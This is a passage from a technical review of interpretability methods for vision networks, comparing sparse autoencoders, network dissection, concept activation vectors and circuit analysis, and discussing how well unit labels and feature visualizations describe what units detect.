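*a* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a learned direction, and each *f* is the activation of one feature, never below zero. There are usually more features than units. Training minimizes the error in the rewritten vector plus a penalty on the total feature activation, so that only a few features are active at once. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations.

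In the example above, describing a dog with the two units takes a total activation of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. A single feature along the dog direction takes a total of only 1, so its penalty is lower. This works because dogs usually appear without cars or lamps. If dogs and cars always appeared together, a single "dog and car" feature would have the lowest penalty.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, using 5 billion activation vectors sampled from ImageNet pictures. In mixed3b, the dictionary (the set of learned directions) was eight times the size of the branch of the layer it covered. Besides the missing curve detectors, it contained cleaner versions of some mixed neurons. One neuron responds to boundaries, most strongly when one side is fur, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

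The autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover feature that still responded to both curves. When Gorton increased the penalty, the leftover feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger, which suggests that the leftover was a flaw in the autoencoder. The change also means that the result depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count, so it shows that some polysemantic neurons can be separated, but not that most can.

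*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of superposition across layers, but acknowledges that the network as a whole is not yet understood. Most recent work in vision studies other networks, especially transformers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features of vision transformers as hypotheses to test by intervening in the model. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a convolutional aircraft classifier. Several features matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but some were still polysemantic, and the features located things only coarsely.

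#### Dead and unstable features

Many features in a trained autoencoder never activate. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) could avoid these dead features for every language model they tried, but for many vision models even the best settings left most features dead.

They traced the problem to units with a large, nearly constant activation. Suppose one unit is always close to 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A new feature that starts with a weight of −0.01 on that unit begins at about −10 for every image, so the ReLU keeps it at zero. Subtracting the average activation before training removed this cause of dead features in all the models tested. It also gave cleaner features in DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model that had been among the worst affected.

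Instability is harder to fix. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) describes four training runs that differed only in their random seed. For a common type of autoencoder trained on DINOv2, an earlier model in the same series, the similarity between the resulting dictionaries was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical. The paper proposes restricting each dictionary direction to a blend of representative activations, and reports much more stable results.

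Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the restricted runs all began with the same dictionary, so they agreed before training started. When they gave each run a different start, the restricted dictionaries ended up further apart (a distance of about 0.35) than ordinary ones (0.17). They tested a language model, so the restriction might still help in vision, but the original comparison cannot show that it does because its restricted runs shared a start.

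#### Accurate reconstruction, unclear features

An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations accurately using features that people cannot interpret. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three vision models and three sets of images. The autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations.

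To score the features, the researchers had one model caption small patches of each picture. A language model then used the captions to infer what each feature detects and predict the feature's activation on other patches. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. The captions leave out visual detail, which may explain some of the shortfall. People's scores agreed moderately with the language model's, but that check covered only two features and 14 pictures. A more serious problem is that the usual measures of interpretability did not agree with this score or with one another, so a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on another.

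### Chosen concepts and discovered features

Fitting a direction to labelled examples avoids some of these problems. In the two-unit example, a user could subtract the average activation for other pictures from the average for dogs, as in a pattern-based CAV. If the other pictures are half cars and half lamps, their average is (−0.25, −0.43), and the difference is (0.75, 1.3), which points exactly in the dog direction. If the other pictures are all cars, the difference is (0, 1.73), which points along unit B alone, 30 degrees away from the dog direction. So a fitted direction depends on the comparison pictures even when the features are perfectly clear.

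In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared fitted and discovered directions on bird photographs labelled with attributes such as a striped belly. For each attribute, they chose up to three autoencoder features that together best predicted the label, and they fitted a linear classifier directly to the labels. Every type of autoencoder did much worse than the classifier. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on the labels, but its success shows that the information was in the model's activations and that the autoencoders had not isolated it.

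They then edited photographs to change one attribute at a time, for example from a plain belly to a striped one. With one common design, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their features responded less reliably to the edits. Some of those features had probably matched an attribute that often occurs with the labeled one. Fitted directions have the same weakness, as the overlapping CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed.

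When someone already has a concept in mind, a fitted direction is usually the better choice, provided the example pictures are good. But someone has to think of the concept first, and few people would have thought to collect pictures of boundaries with fur on one side. An autoencoder can find such a feature, but someone still has to work out what the feature detects, with the same risk of a wrong label as for a unit.

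One practical advantage of single units is that researchers who dissect the same network examine the same units, whereas they can get different features from different autoencoders and different CAVs from different sets of example pictures. That makes units a sensible place to start, as long as readers do not take a label to mean that the unit detects nothing else or that no other unit contributes to the concept.

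## How much of a network each approach covers

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of a network's units for which a method gives some description. This measure can mislead because a method can only describe units in the terms its vocabulary allows, so it helps to compare separately the kinds of features each approach can express.

### Human ratings of dissection labels

Bau and colleagues compared their program's labels with human labels in all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places205. The human labels came from the 2014 study of object detectors in scene networks. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of them. A unit counted as interpretable if the raters agreed with its human label. For these units, raters also judged the program's label, and a second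 group judged the human label again.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human labels judged descriptive | Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Multiplying these shares by the unit counts gives a rough total for the network. Raters accepted the dissection label for about 515 of the 1,376 units (37%) and the human label for about 736 (53%). The real totals may be higher, since the researchers report no ratings for 494 of the units.

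The gap is widest at conv1, and Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden's vocabulary. First-layer filters mostly detect edges at particular angles or colour contrasts. Broden has labels for 11 colours and 47 textures but none for edges or angles. People can describe these filters in their own words, while the program can only assign the nearest available label.

In results published by MIT CSAIL, where network dissection began, most units in three layers fall below the IoU cutoff of 0.04 for a concept label. In the first layer of one AlexNet, 13 of 96 units (14%) pass, and they cover seven concepts. Five of the 13 are labelled "veined", a texture, and six are labelled with the name of a colour. In the third layer of another AlexNet, 101 of 384 units (26%) pass, covering 38 concepts. In a fifth layer, 102 of 256 units (40%) pass, covering 64 concepts. The share of units that pass is higher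 in the later layers, but the networks were trained differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

For example, people described one unit in conv4 as "horizontal lines", but the program labeled it "crosswalk". The label is understandable, because the stripes of a crosswalk often look roughly horizontal in street photographs. Broden includes textures such as "lined" and "banded", but they cover stripes at any angle, and each label applies to a whole picture. A unit that responds to horizontal lines in part of some of these pictures would overlap poorly with either label. Anyone who read only the program's label would think the network had a detector for road crossings.

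Missing labels can't explain every disagreement between people and the program. People called another conv4 unit "windows", which Broden has a label for, but the program chose "chequered". It isn't obvious which label was right, because people judged the unit by its strongest responses, while the program measured overlap across the dataset. Missing labels are therefore a good explanation for most of the gap at conv1, but probably for less of it in later layers.

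Researchers who studied InceptionV1's mixed3b layer by hand also found many units that looked like detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes, but network dissection labeled them as objects that such an early layer probably can't detect. For neuron 372, the best match was "cat", though the neuron seems to detect whiskers that point left.

### High-low frequency detectors

Adding words to a list only helps if someone knows which words are missing. Researchers did not know to look for high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of their patch and blur on the other. Frequency here means spatial frequency, or how rapidly brightness changes from place to place, so fine texture has a high frequency and a blurred background has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), from the same project as the curve study, examines fifteen of these detectors in InceptionV1's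 mixed3a, about 6% of the layer.

In photographs, these neurons often respond to a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. They also respond to the brushed metal of a music player next to its smooth screen, and to the text of a watermark. In some of these places, the frequency changes without a boundary between objects, so "boundary detector" would be the wrong name.

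The researchers also generated artificial patterns that varied in orientation and in the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

#### How the weights produce the response

A network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that already respond to a particular orientation, or it could arrange general detectors for fine and coarse texture on opposite sides. The weights mostly fit the second design. The strongest inputs to every detector come from the same two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one for high frequencies and one for low frequencies, and only the arrangement of the weights changes from one detector to the next.

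To check that the groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights with a few simpler patterns. For one detector, the weight from earlier neuron *c* at position *p* becomes

*w*(*c*, *p*) ≈ *H*(*c*) *s*(*p*) + *L*(*c*) *t*(*p*),

where *H*(*c*) and *L*(*c*) measure how strongly neuron *c* belongs to each group and are never negative. The spatial patterns *s* and *t* can be positive or negative.

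Suppose a toy detector has three positions, from left to right, with weights *s* = (1, 0, −1) for the high-frequency group and *t* = (−1, 0, 1) for the low-frequency group. An image with fine texture on the left and blur on the right produces activations of (1, 0, 0) in the high-frequency group and (0, 0, 1) in the low-frequency group. The weighted sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If fine texture covers all three positions, the high-frequency group contributes 1 − 1 = 0 and the low-frequency group contributes 0. Swapping the texture and blur in the first image gives −2, which the ReLU sets to zero.

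The factorization is a much shorter description than the full set of weights. Each detector has a 3 by 3 grid of weights for each of the 192 neurons in the previous layer, or 1,728 weights, so fifteen detectors have 25,920. The factorization needs 384 numbers for the two groups, which all the detectors share, and 18 more for each detector's spatial patterns, or 654 in total. It is only an approximation, and the article mentions an earlier neuron whose own spatial structure doesn't fit it neatly.

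As with the curve detectors, InceptionV1 first compresses the earlier layer into fewer channels, which could make two clean groups more likely. But the researchers found similar groups in networks without that step. They found the detectors themselves in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. This is better evidence for universality than similar activations alone, because the detectors are also built in similar ways.

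In the next layer, the high-low detectors mainly help find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight detect boundaries of some sort. Many of the eight respond regardless of which side is sharp. A detector for vertical boundaries, for example, gets positive input from high-low detectors facing either way.

#### A similar preference in mice

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* studies brain cells with the two-part patch described earlier. The researchers modelled 1,200 neurons from six mice and tested the models on pictures of birds in which gratings (regular stripes) replaced the bird and the background. For 99.1% of the neurons, the picture with the highest predicted response contained an object boundary. The two sides differed only in spatial frequency in 39.2% of cases and only in orientation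 in 21.6%. These results are model predictions, though the researchers confirmed other predictions about the neurons by showing images to live mice.

Photographers have long used blur to separate a subject from its background, but nobody had thought to list this cue among the things a neuron might detect. Network dissection and CAVs probably wouldn't have suggested it. Once someone has described the cue, people could label it in photographs for network dissection, or a user could collect examples and train a CAV for it.

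### Wider vocabularies for units

Combining the words already on the list is one way to express more features. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) labels units with formulas that use AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, all of them water that isn't blue, and the dataset has 300 pixels of water, 180 of them blue. The label "water" has an IoU of 100/300 = 0.33. The label "water AND NOT blue" covers only 120 pixels, which raises the IoU to 100/120 = 0.83.

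A label that uses OR can describe a unit that responds to several concepts. The earlier toy unit, which responded equally to dogs and cars, had an IoU of 0.5 for each concept alone but has an IoU of 1 for the label "dog OR car".

There are too many formulas to test them all. Broden's 1,197 concepts and three ways of joining them (OR, AND, and AND NOT) give about 15 billion three-concept formulas, including duplicates. Mu and Andreas use beam search, which extends the ten best formulas with every concept at each step and keeps the ten best results. Each step takes about 36,000 tests.

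*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* uses logical formulas over concepts to describe units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places365. Raising the maximum formula length from one concept to ten increased the average IoU between the formulas and the units' activations from 0.059 to 0.099. In a manual inspection of the formulas for 128 units, 69% were judged to combine concepts meaningfully and 31% to join unrelated ones.

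With a full search, allowing longer formulas inevitably raises IoU somewhat, because the program still considers the shorter ones and keeps the best. The rise from 0.059 to 0.099 therefore doesn't prove that the longer labels are better explanations. A formula with ten concepts is also hard to read, and may be closer to a list of the pictures that activate a unit than to a description of what they share.

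Beam search can miss the best formula if the shorter formulas it is built from score poorly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduces a search that avoids this by calculating an upper limit on the IoU that any extension of a formula could reach. If the best formula so far scores 0.12 and no extension of another formula can exceed 0.10, the search can discard all of those extensions. The result is guaranteed to have the highest IoU among the allowed formulas, but it is still limited by the concepts those formulas can use.

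*CoSy* (2024), a framework for testing written labels, notes that the compositional method still needs images with marked regions and mainly suits convolutional units. The method's AND also combines labels only on the same pixel, so it can't express that high-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture beside blur. Other researchers have added relative position to the formulas, but describing these detectors would also require general labels for fine texture and blur.

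#### Written descriptions and open word lists

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list with free text. Their system, MILAN, learned from descriptions that people had written for roughly 20,000 units, with three descriptions for each. Given the set *E* of image regions that most excite a new unit, it looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

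log p(*d* | *E*) − log p(*d*).

The first term favours descriptions that fit the regions, and the second penalizes ones that would fit almost anything. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "dog snouts" has 0.05 and 0.001. "Animals" is the more probable description, but it is only twice as likely as usual and scores 0.7. "Dog snouts" is 50 times as likely as usual and scores 3.9, so MILAN would choose it. Such descriptions can express parts, positions and combinations that no one listed in advance. They still depend on what the human writers noticed in a small set of strongly activating images, and those writers might well have described a high-low frequency detector as "edges of objects".

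CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, labels units without needing marked regions or written descriptions of units. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, to score how well each word fits each picture. It runs a collection of unlabelled images through the network and gives each unit the word whose CLIP scores best match the unit's activations across those images. It labelled every unit in five layers of a 50-layer ResNet in about four minutes, choosing from 20,000 common English words.

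Users can now change the vocabulary just by supplying a different list of words. This is much more practical than Broden, where people had to mark every new concept in photographs. But someone still has to put the right phrase on the list, and CLIP has to recognise it.

More recent systems use language models to propose descriptions. MAIA, from 2024, gives a model tools to generate and edit images so that it can test hypotheses about a unit. Chiaburu and colleagues found weak correlations when a language model described autoencoder features, which is a reason for caution about such systems.

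A system that can write a phrase for anything can label 100% of a network's units, so the number of labelled units no longer measures coverage, and the accuracy of the labels matters much more.

### How much a set of concepts covers

TCAV does not aim to account for every unit, and the user has to think of each concept first. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method intended to remove this dependence on the user.

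ACE starts with pictures of one class and cuts each into segments at several scales, so that some segments show a patch of texture and others a whole object. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size and records the activations at one layer. A clustering program then groups segments with similar activations and discards the ones that fit poorly. Each remaining group serves as the example pictures for a CAV, and TCAV measures how much that group's concept matters to the class. For a class such as "police van", this could produce groups of wheels, windows and road surface without anyone choosing those concepts beforehand.

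In tests with 100 ImageNet classes, people could usually see what the image segments in a group had in common. They picked out a segment added from elsewhere 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled groups. With only the segments from the five most important concepts, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy.

ACE can find only concepts that fit inside a segment. High-low frequency patterns are difficult for it to find, because dividing a picture into uniform areas tends to separate the sharp part from the blurred part, which removes the contrast. ACE is also likely to miss relations between objects that are far apart.

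#### The completeness score

Finding more concepts raises the question of when there are enough. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, answer this by measuring how much of the network's accuracy survives if it has access only to a set of concepts. For each picture, they reduce a layer's activations to one set of scores for the chosen concepts. They then train a small extra network to rebuild the activations from these scores, and feed the result to the unchanged later layers. The completeness score is

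completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy).

Suppose a network with ten equally common classes has an accuracy of 80%, and guessing would give 10%. If its accuracy is 66% when it uses only the concept scores, the concepts' completeness is (66 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 0.8. A score of 1 means the concepts preserve all the accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing.

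Completeness is the only measure here that concerns the network's behaviour as a whole, and without it users of CAVs have no way to find out that their list of concepts is too short. But a set of concepts that nobody understands can easily get a high score. If every activation in the layer counts as a concept, the extra network can copy the activations exactly and the completeness is 1. Yeh and colleagues therefore also reward concepts whose nearest examples resemble one another.

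The completeness score also depends on how hard the task is. If a network only has to distinguish coasts from kitchens, the single concept "sea" might preserve nearly all its accuracy, even if the layer also detects ovens, sand and cupboards. Completeness measures whether the concepts contain enough information to produce the right answers, but the network may reach those answers in another way.

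### The InceptionV1 catalogue

Circuit analysis has no fixed vocabulary, since investigators can make up a name for anything they find. How much of a network it covers depends mostly on how much time people are willing to spend on the analysis.

The OpenAI researchers' catalogue of InceptionV1 covers the first five layers, which have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 neurons. These 1,056 neurons are a little over a tenth of the network's roughly 10,000. The other seven layers contain most of the neurons for recognisable things such as dog heads and cars. The project grew out of Olah's wish to spend at least some time on every neuron in the network, so the team looked at many more than it catalogued.

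The researchers sorted the neurons into families by looking at feature visualizations of each neuron, photographs that excite it, and the weights that connect it to its neighbours. In the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons detect lines. The fourth has detectors for small circles, triangles and the absence of colour, and the fifth has detectors for object boundaries and for fur that parts in a particular direction. Many of these features would be hard to express with Broden's labels.

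The catalogue includes neurons that no one has explained. The researchers describe its families as improvised, and say that some are merely convenient or that they have little confidence in them. They spent only a few minutes on some neurons. In mixed3b, many neurons were too complex to describe simply as detecting a shape or texture, but were not yet specific to any object. Some seemed to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things. The number of neurons that people understand is well below 1,056, but it is hard to say how far below because the families vary so much in reliability.

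The detailed studies cover far fewer neurons. The ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors together make up about 0.25% of the network. Olah and colleagues say they have "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model.

The time needed depends heavily on the standard of evidence. At five minutes per neuron, a first look at all 10,000 would take about 830 hours, which is feasible for a small team. The curve study took months for ten neurons. Families of rotated copies reduce the work of studying every neuron this closely, but nobody knows whether the later layers have enough of them to keep the total manageable.

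Counting neurons may also understate the task if a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers, using dictionaries two to eight times as large as the sets of neurons they covered. The dictionaries for the first three layers contain 1,152 learned directions, compared with 320 neurons. Some of these directions may be redundant or meaningless, since the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, but someone would have to inspect them to find out.

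*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* extends this work to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. It finds similar features grouped in the same branch across layers. It gives examples from the 5 by 5 branch and one 1 by 1 branch rather than a catalogue of the layers.

### Coverage compared

| | Network dissection | Concept activation vectors | Circuit analysis |
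|---|---|---|---|
| What it accounts for | Units, one at a time | Concepts, and their effect on a class score | Neurons or other directions, and the weights between them |
| Extent | Scores every unit; 14% to 40% pass the cutoff in three AlexNet layers | No fixed share of units; completeness gives the share of above-chance accuracy that a set of concepts preserves | 1,056 of about 10,000 InceptionV1 neurons sorted into families; 25 in the two detailed studies |
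| Features it can express | Labelled concepts; later versions add formulas, free text and open word lists | Anything a user can show in examples; with ACE, anything that fits in an image segment | Anything an investigator can recognise and describe |
| Connections between units | None | None | Those in the circuits studied |
| Human work | Large for the original labels, then very little per network | A set of example pictures per concept; with ACE, naming the groups | Minutes per neuron for a first look, months for a detailed study of one family |
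| Main gap | Features missing from the vocabulary | Concepts nobody tries, or that segments cut apart | Most later layers, and neurons with several meanings |

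## Whether a label or a picture says truly what a unit detects

Even if a system can describe every unit in a network, many of its descriptions may be wrong. Dissection labels and feature visualizations are both based mainly on a unit's strongest responses, so researchers have tested how well they describe its weaker ones.

### What an IoU of 0.04 can mean

Network dissection calls a unit a detector once its best IoU passes 0.04. Suppose the unit's mask and the labelled region have equal areas, and a share *p* of each lies in the overlap. The union is then 2 − *p* times as large as either region, so the unit reaches the cutoff when

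*p*/(2 − *p*) = 0.04, which gives *p* = 0.08/1.04 ≈ 0.077.

About 92% of the unit's strong activation can therefore fall outside the concept, while the unit misses about 92% of the concept. A mask that lies wholly inside a concept 25 times its size also scores 1/25 = 0.04. The label is then right everywhere the unit fires, but the unit covers only 4% of the concept.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, recommend reporting two further figures that separate these cases. Activation coverage is the share of the unit's mask that lies on the concept, and detection accuracy is the share of the concept that lies under the mask. When the mask and the concept are the same size, both figures are 7.7%. When the small mask lies inside the large concept, activation coverage is 100% and detection accuracy is 4%.

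The cutoff, an IoU of 0.04, is still well above chance. In the original method, a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept covers 2% of them and is unrelated to the unit, the two share about 0.01% of the pixels, for an IoU of about 0.004. At the cutoff, about 19% of the mask lies on the concept, compared with the 2% expected by chance. A unit that barely passes probably has some connection with its label, but calling it a "detector" is a strong claim.

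### The butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues tested how well such units would work as detectors. They ran AlexNet on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly and examined more than 5,000 units in its last three hidden layers. One unit in the first fully connected layer looked like an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, a precision of 98%, compared with the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required.

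The collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, however, so the top 60 images include fewer than 5% of them. Another 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. A lower threshold catches more butterflies but also lets in more of everything else. To find the best compromise, the researchers maximized

informedness = recall + specificity − 1,

where recall is the share of butterflies above the threshold and specificity is the share of other images below it. A useless unit scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. This unit scored .82, yet Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its best threshold were false alarms.

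That figure seems slightly too high. Since 72 butterflies have zero activation, recall cannot exceed 94.2%, and an informedness of .82 then requires a specificity of at least 87.8%. At most about 88,000 non-butterfly images can therefore pass, so false alarms make up at most about 98.7% of the images that pass. The correction hardly changes the impression that the unit is nearly always wrong.

Most of that impression comes from the rarity of Monarchs, which make up about one image in 581. Here is what a unit with 90% recall and 90% specificity would do with the same collection:

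| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterflies | 1,117 | 124 | 1,241 |
| Other images | 72,030 | 648,265 | 720,295 |

About 98.5% of the unit's firings are wrong (72,030 out of 73,147). If the collection had equal numbers of butterflies and other images, only 10% of the same unit's firings would be wrong. For half of its firings to be right in the real collection, the unit would need a specificity of more than 99.8%.

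A hidden unit also does not have to identify butterflies by itself, because later layers combine its output with many others. Suppose three units each detect Monarchs with 90% recall and 90% specificity, and their errors are independent. All three fire on about 905 Monarchs and 720 other images, so more than half of the images that activate all three are Monarchs. Real units' errors are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows how a unit that is a poor detector by itself can still provide good evidence when combined with others.

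The butterflies the unit misses are stronger evidence against the label, since recall does not depend on how rare a class is. At the threshold where its precision is .98, the unit misses 95% of Monarchs. A unit in the next layer, with a precision of .97, had the network's best result on a stricter test, but only 8% of Monarchs activated it more strongly than every image from other classes. Gale and colleagues conclude that the first unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. That description seems fair, and it is a much weaker claim than "butterfly detector".

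They also found that average activations can mislead. A common selectivity index is (*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *n*), where *m* is a unit's mean activation for one class and *n* is its mean for all other images. If only one maypole image activates the unit, *n* is zero and the index is 1, even though the unit doesn't respond to any other maypole image. One real unit scored .813 for maypoles and .808 for chainsaws on this index.

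### Three bus units

Gale and colleagues also tested the highest-scoring unit that network dissection had labelled "bus" in each of three networks. They ran the networks on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which came from the school bus, trolleybus and minibus classes.

| Network and training images | IoU for "bus" | Buses among the 100 strongest images | Mean activation for buses | Mean activation for other images |
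|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 0.17 | 27 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 0.15 | 45 | 131.9 | 16.1 |

A random set of 100 images would contain 0.3 bus images on average, so the two Places365 units are strongly selective for buses. Most of their top images still belong to other classes, though some of these may contain buses, since ImageNet gives each photograph one label and a street scene with a bus could be labelled "traffic light".

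The label "bus" is much harder to defend for the first unit. None of the 100 images that activate it most strongly came from a bus class, and none of its four example pictures on the network dissection website shows a bus. Across the three networks, the researchers list 49 units that dissection labelled "bus", and 20 of them have no bus in their example pictures.

Still, a higher IoU score tends to mean a better bus unit in VGG-16. The two units with an IoU of 0.15 had 45 and 53 buses among their top 100 images, while the two with an IoU of 0.04 had 12 and 8. But a reader who sees only the label "bus" can't tell whether a unit's IoU is 0.15 or 0.04.

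### Scores that can tell a good label from a bad one

Precision over the top images and IoU can give conflicting results for the same unit, so it matters which one researchers use to judge labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 such scores. It begins with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pet" neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat.

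| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column is what someone measures by looking only at a unit's top images, and it gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". The second column cannot separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU picks out the right label. (The literature uses "precision" and "recall" inconsistently here. Gale and colleagues call the first column precision, and Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall.)

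The researchers turned this example into two sanity checks. One deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which imitates a label that is too specific. The other doubles the number of labels by adding them to random images, which imitates a label that is too general. A sound score should fall in both cases. They ran the checks on units in vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test.

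Five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The score based only on the top images failed completely, because adding false labels never lowered it. Most of the others failed because units fire rarely. If a unit fires on exactly 10 of 100,000 images and its label fits those 10, wrongly applying the label to ten more lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5 but ordinary accuracy only to 0.9999. Balanced accuracy, the measure behind the 85.6% reported for the airplane unit, also failed.

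The checks support Bau and colleagues' use of IoU, because they show that it falls when a label gets worse, but they give no reason to think that the cutoff of 0.04 is good enough. IoU is also not the best score available. Oikarinen and colleagues took units with a known function, such as the class outputs of a classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation reached 0.88 out of 1, IoU 0.81 and the top-images score 0.67. They suspect that IoU does worse than correlation because it reduces every activation to "on" or "off".

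Their result also weakens some of the evidence against network dissection. Raters preferred human labels to dissection labels for AlexNet's units, but they judged the labels against 15 strongly activating images per unit. A label that was too broad could still fit all of those images, so raters would have had little reason to reject it.

Tests that generate new pictures of a concept have the opposite weakness, a bias towards unit labels that are too narrow. They usually compare the generated pictures with ordinary photographs, some of which contain the concept but aren't labelled with it. The bias arises because the scores suited to this comparison allow for those missing labels. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining such tests with one that is biased towards unit labels that are too broad.

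People can also rate labels on images from the whole range of activations, but random sampling makes this expensive. If a unit fires on one image in 1,000, a rater has to look at about 1,000 random images to see it fire once. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cuts the cost by a factor of about 30 using importance sampling, which shows raters the informative images more often and then gives those images less weight in the average.

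Other recent measures assess a unit's example pictures rather than its label. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces automatic scores for how clearly the pictures share a theme and whether they show several distinct themes, and compares these scores with people's judgements. A high clarity score helps in choosing which units to study, but the shared theme could still be a poor guide to the unit's other responses.

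### Weaker activations

La Rosa and colleagues extended dissection labels to weaker activations. Their method sorts all of a unit's non-zero activations into clusters, from weak to strong, and searches for the formula with the highest IoU in each cluster. A unit can then have five labels, one for each range of activation.

They also propose a more direct check on a label, called label masking. A program hides everything in a photograph except the regions that fit the label, runs the network again, and compares the unit's activations with the original ones. If a unit labelled "airplane" responds to the airplane and not to the sky around it, its activations should stay about the same.

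Labels for the weakest activation ranges often give little information about an individual unit. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that these labels tend to combine colours and backgrounds, as in "sky OR blue", and that most units get the same ones. It calls these activations unspecialized, meaning that no one can link them to a specific behaviour.

The network appears to use weaker activations as well as the strongest ones. In the same work, masking the narrow top range changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the lower ranges did. A label for the top 0.5% may therefore be correct and still leave out much of what the unit contributes. This is a reason to examine every level of activation, as the curve study did.

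### Whether pictures help people predict a unit

Circuit researchers value feature visualizations partly because they should separate what excites a neuron, such as dog eyes, from what merely accompanies it in photographs, such as the rest of the face. A natural way to test the value of such a picture is to see whether it improves people's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the difference explanation utility:

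utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict which images activate units in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. These reference images were either feature visualizations or ImageNet photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would also strongly activate the unit.

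People shown feature visualizations were right 82% of the time. Without any reference images, people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the visualizations do carry information about a unit. People shown photographs were right 92% of the time, and they were also faster and more confident. The gap was wider in a second experiment, with 72% for visualizations and 91% for photographs. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised by the result.

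Borowski and colleagues also checked several possible explanations for their results. Experts did no better than people without experience of neural networks. Units that circuit researchers had picked as especially clear were not significantly easier than random ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that published visualizations work only because someone selected them. Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. They reply that their purpose was to explain how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether visualizations are better at isolating causes.

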